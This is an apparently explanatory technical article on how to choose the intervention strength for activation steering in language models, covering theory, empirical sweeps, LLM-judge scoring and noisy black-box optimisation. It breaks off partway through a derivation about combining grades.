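# Choosing intervention strengths in language models by noisy black-box optimisation

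## What is an intervention strength, and why is it hard to choose?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. An experimenter adds a fixed vector to the numbers inside one of the model's layers as it runs, which shifts the output towards some topic or behaviour. The intervention strength, α, is the number that multiplies the vector before it is added. If α is too small, the intended behaviour does not appear, and if it is too large, the output degrades. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, point out that people have proposed many ways to choose the vector but understand far less about how strongly to apply it. Researchers mostly try some values and read the output, which is slow and not very reliable.

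### The running vector inside a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Most current models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers called its embedding, and then passes this vector through the layers (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token position at a time. Each block computes a vector and adds it to its input.

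Since everything happens by addition, one can picture a single running vector at each token position. Its name is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer ℓ compactly:

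$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix that yields one number per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program draws the next token at random from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the token after that.

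Elhage and colleagues compare the residual stream, which does no processing of its own, to a communication channel. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers to read, unless some layer removes it. Steering can work because later layers process a vector added by an experimenter in exactly the same way as one computed by an earlier layer.

### Adding a vector

The standard intervention is one line:

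$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. At α = 0 the model's behaviour is unchanged, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. Steering does not change the model's weights. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) count the continuous strength as an advantage over prompting, because one can steer harder by raising α without changing the prompt.

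They compute v from only two short prompts, "Love" and "Hate", by running the model on each, recording the activations at the same layer, and subtracting. With more examples, v becomes a difference of means, which is the average activation over texts that show the behaviour minus the average over texts that do not. Suppose d = 2 and these averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1). Then v = (2, 0), and a token whose residual stream is (0.5, 2) moves to (2.5, 2) at α = 1 and to (6.5, 2) at α = 3. The operation is the same in real models, which have hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions.

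A sparse autoencoder offers another source of vectors. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each d_i is a fixed direction, or feature. The number f_i(x), which is never negative, is how strongly that feature is active on the current token, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity, so most of the f_i are zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token. Many features had a readable meaning, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. To steer with a feature, an experimenter can use its direction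 d_i as v.

Autoencoder features don't require anyone to specify the concept in advance, but someone has to work out afterwards what each feature means, and a vector with the wrong label won't steer towards the intended concept at any strength. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods on two of Google's Gemma models, reports an average score of 0.165 for autoencoder features and 0.239 for differences of means, on a scale from 0 to 2, using the best-scoring strength for each concept. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, by using supervision to select and label the features. A good part of the earlier weakness therefore came from which features people picked.

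Values of α are hard to compare across papers because they depend on the length of v. Doubling v and halving α gives the same intervention. Turner and colleagues leave v at its natural length and usually search coefficients between 3 and 20. Wu and colleagues scale v to length 1 and multiply a "steering factor" by the largest activation recorded for the concept. A strength of 10 in one paper can therefore be a much weaker intervention than a strength of 10 in another.

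### Clamping, and other knobs

Templeton and colleagues did not add a fixed amount of their features. They clamped them, which means forcing a feature's activity to a chosen value c at every token position. In detail, they split the activation x into the autoencoder's reconstruction and whatever the reconstruction misses, replace f_i(x) by c in the first part, and leave the second part alone. The two parts sum to x, so the result simplifies to

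$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

So clamping is also addition, but with a strength that varies from token to token. With c = 10, clamping adds 10 where the feature's activity is 0, adds 6 where it is 4, and subtracts 2 where it is 12. Plain addition with α = 10 adds 10 in all three cases.

Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum observed activity made Claude 3 Sonnet start identifying itself as the bridge. Values around 100 times the maximum typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Anthropic's May 2024 announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, describes the same operation as tuning a feature's strength up or down.

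Some implementations discard the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) passes only the edited reconstruction to the next component. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids this because it can introduce reconstruction error into the model, and instead uses the feature's direction as an ordinary steering vector. The concern is reasonable because the autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and discarding the rest could noticeably disturb a model even without steering.

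Clamping is not clearly better than adding. Wu and colleagues found it worse on average (0.088 against 0.165 for adding), though the gap was small at the later of the two layers they tested in the larger model. The successes with Claude involved a different, proprietary model and features that the researchers had chosen by hand. The difference matters little here, because clamping only replaces α with c, which someone still has to set.

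A few related interventions also have strengths. Each head in an attention block adds its own vector to the residual stream, and an experimenter can multiply that vector by a number. Multiplying by 0 removes the head's contribution, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 doubles it. Turner and colleagues count removing heads as a form of activation engineering, although researchers mostly do it to interpret models. An experimenter can also steer with several vectors at once, perhaps at different layers, and then α is a list of numbers.

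### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose someone has a steering vector for lighthouses and wants to know how good α = 6 is. This example is invented, but it follows the procedure in AxBench.

The experimenter sets α to 6 and draws a prompt at random from a collection that resembles the intended use. Wu and colleagues drew theirs from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of instructions. Suppose the prompt asks for a bakery name. The model computes its next-token probabilities with 6v added at the chosen layer, draws a token, appends it, and repeats until it has produced one answer, of up to 128 tokens in AxBench. Wu and colleagues sample at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Each token is drawn at random, and the early draws matter most because the rest of the answer continues from them.

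An LLM judge, a second language model that follows a written rubric, then grades the answer. Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and called it three times per answer, once for each score. The concept score measures how well the answer brings in the concept, the instruct score how well it relates to the instruction, and the fluency score how natural the language is. Each score is 0, 1 or 2, and the judge must write a short explanation before giving it. Wu and colleagues first tried a single combined question, but the judge tended to overlook a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. They added the fluency score because a steered model can otherwise score well with loose fragments of relevant words.

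The three grades become one number through their harmonic mean, which is 3 divided by the sum of the reciprocals, or 0 if any grade is 0. If the bakery answer proposes "The Lamp Room" and mentions a lighthouse once, it might earn 1, 2 and 2, and the score is 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. That is the whole yield of one evaluation. Here are three more at the same strength:

| Prompt | Answer at α = 6 | Concept | Instruct | Fluency | Score |
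|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a bakery | "The Lamp Room", one mention of a lighthouse | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Remove a coffee stain | Sound advice, no lighthouse | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Name a bakery, sampled again | "Golden Crust", no lighthouse | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Plan a weekend trip | Lighthouse after lighthouse, hardly a plan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

The second row differs from the first because the prompt changed, and the third differs because random sampling produced a different output from the same prompt. The judge adds more randomness. In AxBench, it also runs at temperature 1.0, so grading the same text twice can give different scores.

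The published samples from AxBench show similar jumps, although they come from different methods and strengths. All of them respond to a request to explain natural selection, with positive sentiment as the concept. An unsteered model with a suitable prompt received grades of 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5. A weakly steered model received 0, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 0. A more strongly steered model wrote about picnics and laughter and never mentioned natural selection. Its printed grades are also 0, 2 and 1, which looks backwards because the response was cheerful but ignored the request. Since these grades match those of the previous sample, a copying error is more likely than a mistake by the judge, but the printed grades would be the same in either case.

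### What kind of problem this is

In the lighthouse example, the score is what the optimisation literature calls a black-box objective: the experimenter can try α = 6 and observe a score of 1.5, but has no formula or gradient relating the two. The score is noisy, since repeated trials at α = 6 gave 1.5, 0, 0 and 1.2. It is also non-differentiable, because changing α from 6 to 6.01 either leaves every token and grade the same or changes one, and then the score can jump from 1.5 to 0 with no slope to follow. Evaluating it also takes a lot of computation, since each row of the table took up to 128 runs of the steered model and three calls to the judge.

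The amount of testing grows quickly. Wu and colleagues tested 14 strengths on 10 prompts each, which required 140 answers and 420 grades for each steering vector. Across their 500 concepts, that makes 70,000 answers for each steering method at each layer.

A value of α chosen for one vector or prompt may not suit another. Templeton and colleagues found that the strength needed for an interesting effect varies between features, and Wu and colleagues found that the best strength varies between concepts. Even for a single vector, the analysis by Taimeskhanov and colleagues implies that the useful range changes with the prompt. Their theorem concerns a much simplified model, but they also checked its predictions on eleven real ones. Any single α is therefore a compromise across prompts, and what matters is the expected score J(α), which is averaged over the intended prompts and the model's random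 sampling and cannot be observed directly.

An experimenter can collect only a limited number of answers, say 140. They choose a strength for each answer and can use all the earlier scores to do so. After the last answer they must commit to one strength α, which is judged by its expected score rather than by the noisy scores it received during the search.

If α = 6 is tested on the coffee stain prompt and scores 0, while α = 9 is tested on the weekend trip prompt and scores 1.2, then 9 looks better, but the difference may be due more to the prompts than to the strengths. Testing each strength on more prompts makes the comparison fairer, but with a fixed number of answers, fewer strengths can be tested. The same 140 answers could be divided among 14 strengths with 10 prompts each, or 140 strengths with one prompt each, or they could go mostly to whichever region looked promising after the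 first 20.

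## How does behaviour change as the strength grows?

The best way to divide 140 answers among strengths depends on the shape of J(α). Testing a few well-spaced strengths will find a single broad hump, but will probably miss a narrow peak in a curve that is flat almost everywhere else. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the shape mathematically for their simplified model, and other groups have measured it by trying many strengths.

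### A model simple enough to solve

In the simplified setting, the vocabulary splits into separate groups of tokens called concepts. Lowercase letters might be one concept and capitals another. Every context contains tokens from only one concept. A token z follows contexts of its own concept with probability a_z, and all other contexts with a smaller probability b_z.

The model has no layers. It stores one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits, which the softmax turns into probabilities. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly, and that v is a difference of means. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words.

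Since W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv, steering adds to each token's logit an amount proportional to α. Up to a constant that the softmax ignores, the amount per unit of α is

$$M(z) = \text{average of } \log p(z) \text{ over positive contexts} - \text{average of } \log p(z) \text{ over negative contexts}$$

M(z) is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. After the softmax, the steered probability is

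$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

The other results for the simplified model follow from this formula.

### Most tokens rise and then fall

This example uses the lighthouse vector again and assumes that only four tokens can come next in the answer about a bakery. The numbers are invented, but the formula gives every column after the first.

| | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 |
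|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "beacon" (M = 2) | 1% | 9% | 40% | 76% | 92% |
| "harbour" (M = 1) | 4% | 13% | 22% | 15% | 7% |
| "shop" (M = 0) | 45% | 55% | 33% | 8% | 1% |
| "bread" (M = −1) | 50% | 23% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Both lighthouse tokens | 5% | 22% | 62% | 91% | 99% |
| Average M | −0.44 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 1.67 | 1.90 |

"Harbour" belongs to the target concept, and yet its probability peaks near α = 2 and then drops. The derivative explains why:

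$$\frac{d\,p_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\,\big(M(z) - \bar M(\alpha)\big)$$

M̄(α), shown in the last row of the table, is the average of M weighted by the current next-token probabilities. A token gains probability while its M is above this average. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so the average rises with α, at a rate equal to the variance of M. It eventually exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M, which gain probability throughout. Tokens with the lowest M lose probability throughout. Off-target tokens have lower M than target tokens, so they peak earlier, as "shop" does here.

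The peak also depends on the prompt, because the starting probabilities p(z) vary between prompts while M(z) stays the same. Less steering is needed when the prompt already makes the concept more likely. For example, if the prompt is about a trip to the coast and the four tokens start at 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%, "harbour" peaks near α = 0.9 instead of 2.

### The concept as a whole follows an S-curve

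Adding up the target tokens gives a simpler picture. Let F(α) be their total probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that

$$\log\frac{F(\alpha)}{1-F(\alpha)} = r + \nu(\alpha), \qquad\text{so}\qquad F(\alpha) = \tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\frac{r+\nu(\alpha)}{2}\Big)$$

The constant r depends on the unsteered probability. The function ν starts at 0, and its slope is the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. For the target concept this slope is always positive, so F always rises. If the slope were constant, F would be an exact logistic curve. In the table, the log-odds on the left-hand side rise at a nearly constant rate, 1.7 to 1.9 per unit of α, and the total rises from 5% to 99% in an S-shaped curve.

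*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reaches a similar result from a different starting point. It treats an activation as a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, and derives that the log-odds of a concept are exactly linear in the strength. Both derivations depend on a linear step from activations to log-odds, so their agreement supports the result less than agreement between two unrelated arguments would.

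If a concept contains neither the highest nor the lowest M, its probability falls to zero under strong steering in either direction. The theory paper's text describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula gives zero.

### Damage starts slowly

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average, over a large body of text, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Near α = 0, Taimeskhanov and colleagues find that steering raises it by

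$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac12\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}(M)}\;\alpha^2$$

The variance of M is computed under each context's unsteered next-token probabilities, then averaged over contexts. There is no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest cross-entropy it can reach on its data, so the slope at α = 0 is zero.

In the bakery example, the variance is 0.39, and the damage is about 0.002 at α = 0.1 and 0.008 at α = 0.2. The probability of the lighthouse tokens rises from 5% without steering to 5.9% at α = 0.1 and 6.9% at α = 0.2. Doubling a small strength roughly doubles the benefit and quadruples the damage, so weak steering does little damage relative to its benefit.

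Real models are not perfectly trained, and a little steering can improve them on other measures of quality. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, found that some weak interventions raised a model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When they reversed the direction, the gains disappeared or became losses, as one would expect if accuracy peaks slightly away from α = 0.

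### Very strong steering erases the prompt

The simplified model leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard length before each block reads it and again before the model computes the logits. A common version is

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\odot\gamma$$

where γ is a fixed list of learned weights and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose an experimenter adds αv at some layer. At the end of the network the residual stream is h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is the sum of everything the later blocks add. Those blocks only read normalised vectors, whose length does not grow with α, so R(α) stays bounded. Dividing a vector by a positive number does not change its normalised version, and therefore

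$$\mathrm{LN}\big(h+\alpha v+R(\alpha)\big) = \mathrm{LN}\Big(v+\frac{h+R(\alpha)}{\alpha}\Big)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathrm{LN}(v) \quad\text{as } \alpha\to\infty$$

The prompt enters only through the fraction, which goes to zero. The logits approach a fixed list that depends on v and W alone.

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, v = (2, 0) and h = (0.5, 2), so the stream at α = 100 is (200.5, 2). Ignoring γ and the later blocks, normalisation turns this into (1.41, 0.01). A very different prompt with h = (−1, −3) gives (1.41, −0.02), which is almost the same vector. The model then has nearly the same next-token probabilities whatever the user asked. This is consistent with the nonsense Templeton and colleagues got from extreme clamping. It also means cross-entropy levels off at a high value.

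### Measuring strength against the activation norm

In that derivation, the prompt fades when the length of αv is large compared with the length of the rest of the residual stream. That ratio is therefore a more natural unit than α. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines it as

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v\rVert}{r_\ell}$$

where r_ℓ is the average length, or norm, of the unsteered residual stream at layer ℓ. If r_ℓ is 100 and v has length 10, then η = 0.2 corresponds to α = 2.

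Norms differ widely between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports averages of about 1,577 for a Qwen model, 772 for a Gemma model and 35 for a Llama model at the layers it steers. A vector of length 10 is therefore 29% of the average norm in the Llama model but 0.6% in the Qwen model. Norms also grow with depth in Gemma 2 2B, and *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason the same coefficient has different effects at different layers. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) scales by the norm to compare models of different sizes.

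*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the added vector by the norm of each token's own activation, trying fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Using the layer's average norm is simpler, but that average depends on which tokens are included. In the Qwen model above, the norm averaged 1,577 over the prompt but only about 840 over the generated answer, so a coefficient based on the prompt average makes the vector almost twice as strong relative to the activations during generation as intended.

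*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) argues against using the activation norm as the unit of strength. In its model, the activations had norms of about 244 to 391, while the steering vectors had lengths of 33 to 59. The vector represents the difference between frightening and neutral scenes, and one full activation norm is roughly seven times that difference, so the paper uses the vector's length as the unit instead. Either unit can describe the same intervention, but a search measured in norms should start with small fractions, because one whole steering vector is about 0.14 activation norms in that model.

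### What eleven real models did

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on models from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and sycophancy. They built each concept's vector from 500 texts that showed the concept and 500 that did not.

They estimated the concept probability at each strength by sampling 32 answers to each of 12 prompts and asking another model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the concept was present. Each point on a curve therefore took 384 answers, nearly three times the whole budget of 140 in the earlier example. They measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text.

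The cross-entropy prediction was the most reliable, with every model showing a valley around α = 0 and a plateau at large strengths. The rise and fall of single tokens also appeared across models and concepts, although at early layers the tokens often had little to do with the concept. The S-curve prediction was less reliable. The appendix describes it as more often true than false, with messier curves for early layers, harder concepts such as lying, and Llama 2.

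Some of the irregularity came from the model's answers, because at certain strengths a punctuation mark became the most likely next token and the text degenerated before it clearly expressed the concept. Scoring errors by the judge also contributed. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured concept probability rose early, dipped, and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A search algorithm would not have distinguished this false peak from a real one. A stricter judging prompt with examples removed most of it.

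### Other sweeps find a hump

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. As the coefficient grew, coherence and relevance fell steadily, approaching zero at large coefficients. The trait score rose, peaked at a low to moderate coefficient, and then fell.

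That last result seems to contradict the S-curve, in which the concept's presence never declines. The judges probably explain much of the difference. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told theirs to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. Bas and Novak used a separate rubric for each trait, and a string of repeated words may not count as showing a personality. The curve that a search optimises therefore depends partly on the grading instructions.

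The effect peaked at different strengths for different behaviours. Most traits got worse with stronger steering over the range tested, but a few formatting habits improved. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples tolerated higher coefficients. The evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence about which categories steer best. The paper's strength sweep ranks persona archetypes such as pirates above personality traits, but in its later comparison with prompting, archetypes score 67.1 and personality traits score 90.8.

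When Bas and Novak tried to predict steering success from the vector itself, they found essentially no correlation between the trait scores and how far apart the positive and negative examples were (r = −0.045).

Yang and colleagues ran a larger comparison, SteerScope, of 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. For most methods that use a vector, they tried 14 factors from 0.2 to 5. They measured how strongly the answers expressed the concept, as well as eleven possible side effects on areas such as fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics and safety. Stronger expression generally came with more side effects.

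They then picked the factor with the best average of AxBench's combined score. For differences of means, it was 0.8 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.2 on the 9-billion one. For vectors from a linear classifier, it was 3 on the smaller model and 5 on the larger. Since 5 was the highest factor they tried, the best value for that method may be higher. Even at the best factor, the losses could outweigh the gain. In a test on English prompts with the smaller model, differences of means raised concept expression by 0.31 points but lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26, all on scales from 0 to 2.

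The combined score also peaked at moderate strengths in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), which tested Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern was clearest for broad targets and less consistent for detailed ones.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) maps this change in the most detail. It covers 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, across 150 concepts and 50 prompts, with 45 strengths for one type of vector and 18 for another. A judge labelled each answer as under-steered, successful or over-steered. As α grew, under-steering became less common, over-steering became more common, and the success rate rose and then fell.

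Only 11% to 23% of answers were successful, depending on the model, the method and the range of strengths tried. Some concepts went from under-steered to over-steered within a small range of α, while others had a wide usable range. Results also shifted between prompts, as the theory predicts, but less than between concepts, so reusing a strength from a different concept is riskier than reusing one from a different prompt.

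### What this means for a search

The search interval has a natural upper limit, because beyond some strength the output no longer depends on the prompt. Steering usually works in a range inside the interval, and the score is flat on both sides of that range. At weak strengths, the concept's probability may grow tenfold, say from 0.1% to 1%, without the concept appearing in any sampled answer. Even if 2% of answers at some strength show the concept, a sample of ten will miss it about 82% of the time. At strengths above the working range, every answer is incoherent, and a harmonic mean again gives 0. An optimiser that starts in either flat region gets only scores of 0, which provide no basis for choosing whether to raise or lower the strength.

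Averaging over prompts can also make the hump in J(α) lower and wider than it is for a single prompt. If one prompt works for α between 4 and 6 and another for α between 7 and 9, no single strength works for both. Some methods therefore adapt the strength to each prompt.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a selection rule in two steps:

1. Find α⋆, the largest strength before the model clearly degenerates, for instance by putting nearly all its probability on a few tokens or by ignoring the prompt. Search only between 0 and α⋆.
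2. Within that interval, choose the strength that makes the concept most present while keeping the loss of quality within a budget, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

Part of the first step can be done without generating answers or using a judge. An experimenter can run two unrelated prompts at the same strength and compare the next-token probabilities. If they are almost identical, α is too high. This check gives only an upper limit, because text can become incoherent at strengths well below the one at which the prompt stops affecting the predictions.

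Raj tested a version of the second step on four models and seven behaviours, with a budget that capped the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks. The procedure tried nine coefficients between −2 and 2 and picked the one with the largest behavioural effect among those within the budget. Raj then tested each choice, unchanged, on new questions. The behavioural effects held up well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the old and new data. But with a budget of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen coefficients still had a clear behavioural effect and stayed within the budget. The figure was 72.7% with a budget of 3 points and 76.8% with 5. The benchmarks had between about 1,200 and 1,500 questions each, so a loss of one point is only 12 to 15 questions, and chance can easily decide whether a coefficient passes.

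## What should the chosen strength maximise?

Raj's budget for lost accuracy is one way to balance the concept against the quality of the text. Researchers use several others, which can lead to quite different strengths even when applied to the same answers. An experimenter therefore has to choose a target before using any of the 140 answers.

### The expected score, part by part

The expected score is

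$$J(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\alpha(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,s(x,y)\,\big]$$

D is the distribution of prompts that the steered model will receive in use. For a prompt x, p_α(y | x) is the probability that the model steered at strength α writes the answer y. This is the product of the probabilities of y's tokens, each given the text before it. The score s(x, y) is the number the judge gives the answer, averaged over repeated gradings if the judge is random.

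A search estimates J only for the prompts, sampling settings and judge it uses. If those differ from the ones used in practice, collecting more answers reduces the noise in the estimate but not the error caused by the mismatch.

Prompts differ even between experiments on the same benchmark. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, reran part of AxBench but used Alpaca-Eval instructions only for concepts related to code, with a different instruction set for text concepts and school maths problems for mathematical concepts. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, had GPT-5 write 100 test questions for each concept from the concept's definition. If such questions already encourage the model to express the concept, it needs less steering on them than on ordinary prompts, and a strength tuned on them will be too weak for ordinary prompts.

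Answer length matters because a steered answer can break down at any token. Suppose each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a stretch of gibberish. Then 88% of 128-token answers stay intact, but only 60% of 512-token answers do. A longer answer also gives the concept more chances to appear, so weaker steering is enough to make it appear at least once. For both reasons, the best strength is lower for longer answers, and a search on short answers will tend to pick a strength that is too high for long ones. Wu and colleagues stopped answers at 128 tokens and Robertson and colleagues at 256, and many real answers are longer.

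The objective also depends on which model judges the answers. Robertson and colleagues had three judge models grade the same 88,000 answers, which covered 20 concepts at many combinations of layer and strength. The average concept score was 59 out of 100 under one judge, 48 under another and 40 under the third. The same combination scored highest under all three judges for 9 of the 20 concepts, while for 4 concepts each judge gave its highest score to a different combination. The judges agreed much better on which concepts were easy to steer.

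### Greedy decoding optimises something else

The temperature T divides every logit before the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the likeliest tokens. In the limit T = 0, called greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token. The four-token bakery example from the previous section shows the effect. The entries are the probability that the next token is "beacon" or "harbour":

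| | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 5% | 22% | 62% | 91% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.4% | 7% | 65% | 99% |
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Greedy decoding removes sampling noise, because the same prompt at the same strength always gives the same answer. Robertson and colleagues decode greedily and also run their judge at temperature 0, so testing a setting twice on the same 100 questions gives the same result. A different 100 questions would still give a different average.

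But the greedy score is a different quantity from the score under sampling. In the example, "beacon" overtakes "shop" at α ≈ 1.90. Greedy decoding never produces a lighthouse token just below that strength and always produces one just above it, while sampling at temperature 1 produces one about 58% of the time on both sides. A search using the greedy score would therefore record a jump from failure to success at 1.90, where a user of the sampled model would notice no change.

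The chosen strength should maximise the score under greedy decoding if the deployed model also decodes greedily. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) uses sampled answers when steering personality traits and greedy decoding when steering the format of answers, so its results on the two tasks estimate performance under different decoding methods.

### Why J can be smooth when every score jumps

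With a maximum length, the number of possible answers is finite, and the expectation is an ordinary sum:

$$J(\alpha)=\sum_x D(x)\sum_y p_\alpha(y\mid x)\,s(x,y)$$

The strength α affects J only through p_α. Grades are discrete, but a text's grade does not depend on the strength that produced it, so the grades are fixed weights in this sum. A small change in α causes a small change in the residual stream, then in the logits, and then in the probabilities after the softmax. J is therefore as smooth as the functions inside the network. Some networks use functions with corners, so J could have corners too, but it has no jumps.

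Suppose each answer is a single token that scores 1 if it is a lighthouse token and 0 otherwise. In the bakery example, J rises from 0.224 at α = 1 to 0.227 at α = 1.01. A single trial cannot show this increase, because it returns only 0 or 1.

The expected score can change steeply with strength even if the curve is smooth. If slightly stronger steering lowers the probability of every token in a particular 128-token answer by 1%, the probability of the whole answer falls by 72%. Smoothness guarantees only that strengths close enough together have similar expected scores, so answers at 5.9 and 6.1 can help estimate the score at α = 6. How close the strengths must be depends on the concept.

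This argument fails with greedy decoding, because each prompt's score is then a step function of α. Averaging over 100 prompts still gives a step function, with more and smaller steps.

### Combining the grades

Most judges give at least two grades, one for the concept and one or more for quality, and the experimenter has to turn them into a single target. In this invented example, every answer at a given strength gets the same two grades out of 100:

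| | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 6 | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0 | 5 | 30 | 60 | 75 |
| Coherence | 98 | 90 | 66 | 36 | 10 |
| Arithmetic mean | **49** | 47.5 | 48 | 48 | 42.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 9 | 41 | **45** | 18 |
| Product ÷ 100 | 0 | 4.5 | 20 | **22** | 7.5 |
| Concept, if coherence is at least 60 | 0 | 5 | **30** | – | – |

The arithmetic mean is highest with no steering. An unsteered model already gets nearly full marks for coherence, so its mean is close to 50, and steering raises the mean only if the concept grade rises more than the coherence grade falls. The problem is worse with three grades, because two of them measure quality. On AxBench's scales for concept, instruct and fluency, an unsteered model gets roughly 0, 2 and 2, for a mean of about 1.3 out of 2. A Llama 3.1 8B model steered towards the Eiffel Tower, at the best strength from a sweep, averaged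 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78 over 400 prompts. The mean of those grades is 1.05, so by this measure the model was better unsteered. The same holds for the differences of means that Yang and colleagues tested, where relevance and fluency together lost more than the concept gained.

Robertson and colleagues nevertheless use the arithmetic mean of concept and coherence as their main target. They dropped a third grade, for relevance, because it closely followed coherence at the strengths the search selected. Most of their best results are far above 50, so the weakness seldom matters, but it may matter for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B. That model's best score for the concept "evil" was 55, and a search for the Golden Gate Bridge restricted to 15 layers ended between 46 and 48. They report no unsteered score, but a perfectly coherent answer with no trace of the bridge would get 50.

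The harmonic mean and the product both give 0 when either grade is 0, which rules out choosing the unsteered model. For two grades, the harmonic mean equals the product divided by the arithmetic mean, and the two measures are often highest at similar strengths. Robertson and colleagues switch to the product when they compare judges. But both measures give 0 to a sensible answer without the concept and to a page of gibberish, so they don't distinguish between these two failures.

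Arad and colleagues choose strengths without a judge. They count how often a feature's characteristic tokens appear in the text and divide the count by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model. They exclude strengths at which those tokens appear more than three times per text on average, because a model can get a high count by repeating one word endlessly. They report results with AxBench's three grades, so the strength they select may not be the one with the best reported score.

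### Averaging first or combining first

Using a harmonic mean also requires deciding when to average over answers. One can take the harmonic mean of each answer's three grades and then average the results, or average each grade over all answers and then take the harmonic mean of the three averages. For the four lighthouse answers, the first method gives 0.68. The second gives 1.21, because the average grades are 0.75, 1.75 and 1.75.

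For the Eiffel Tower model, the average grades combine to

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{1.03}+\frac{1}{1.35}+\frac{1}{0.78}} \approx 1.00$$

but the average of the per-answer harmonic means was only 0.44.

Combining last can never give the lower number. The harmonic mean H is a concave function, which implies

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n H(c_i,r_i,f_i)\;\le\;H(\bar c,\bar r,\bar f)$$

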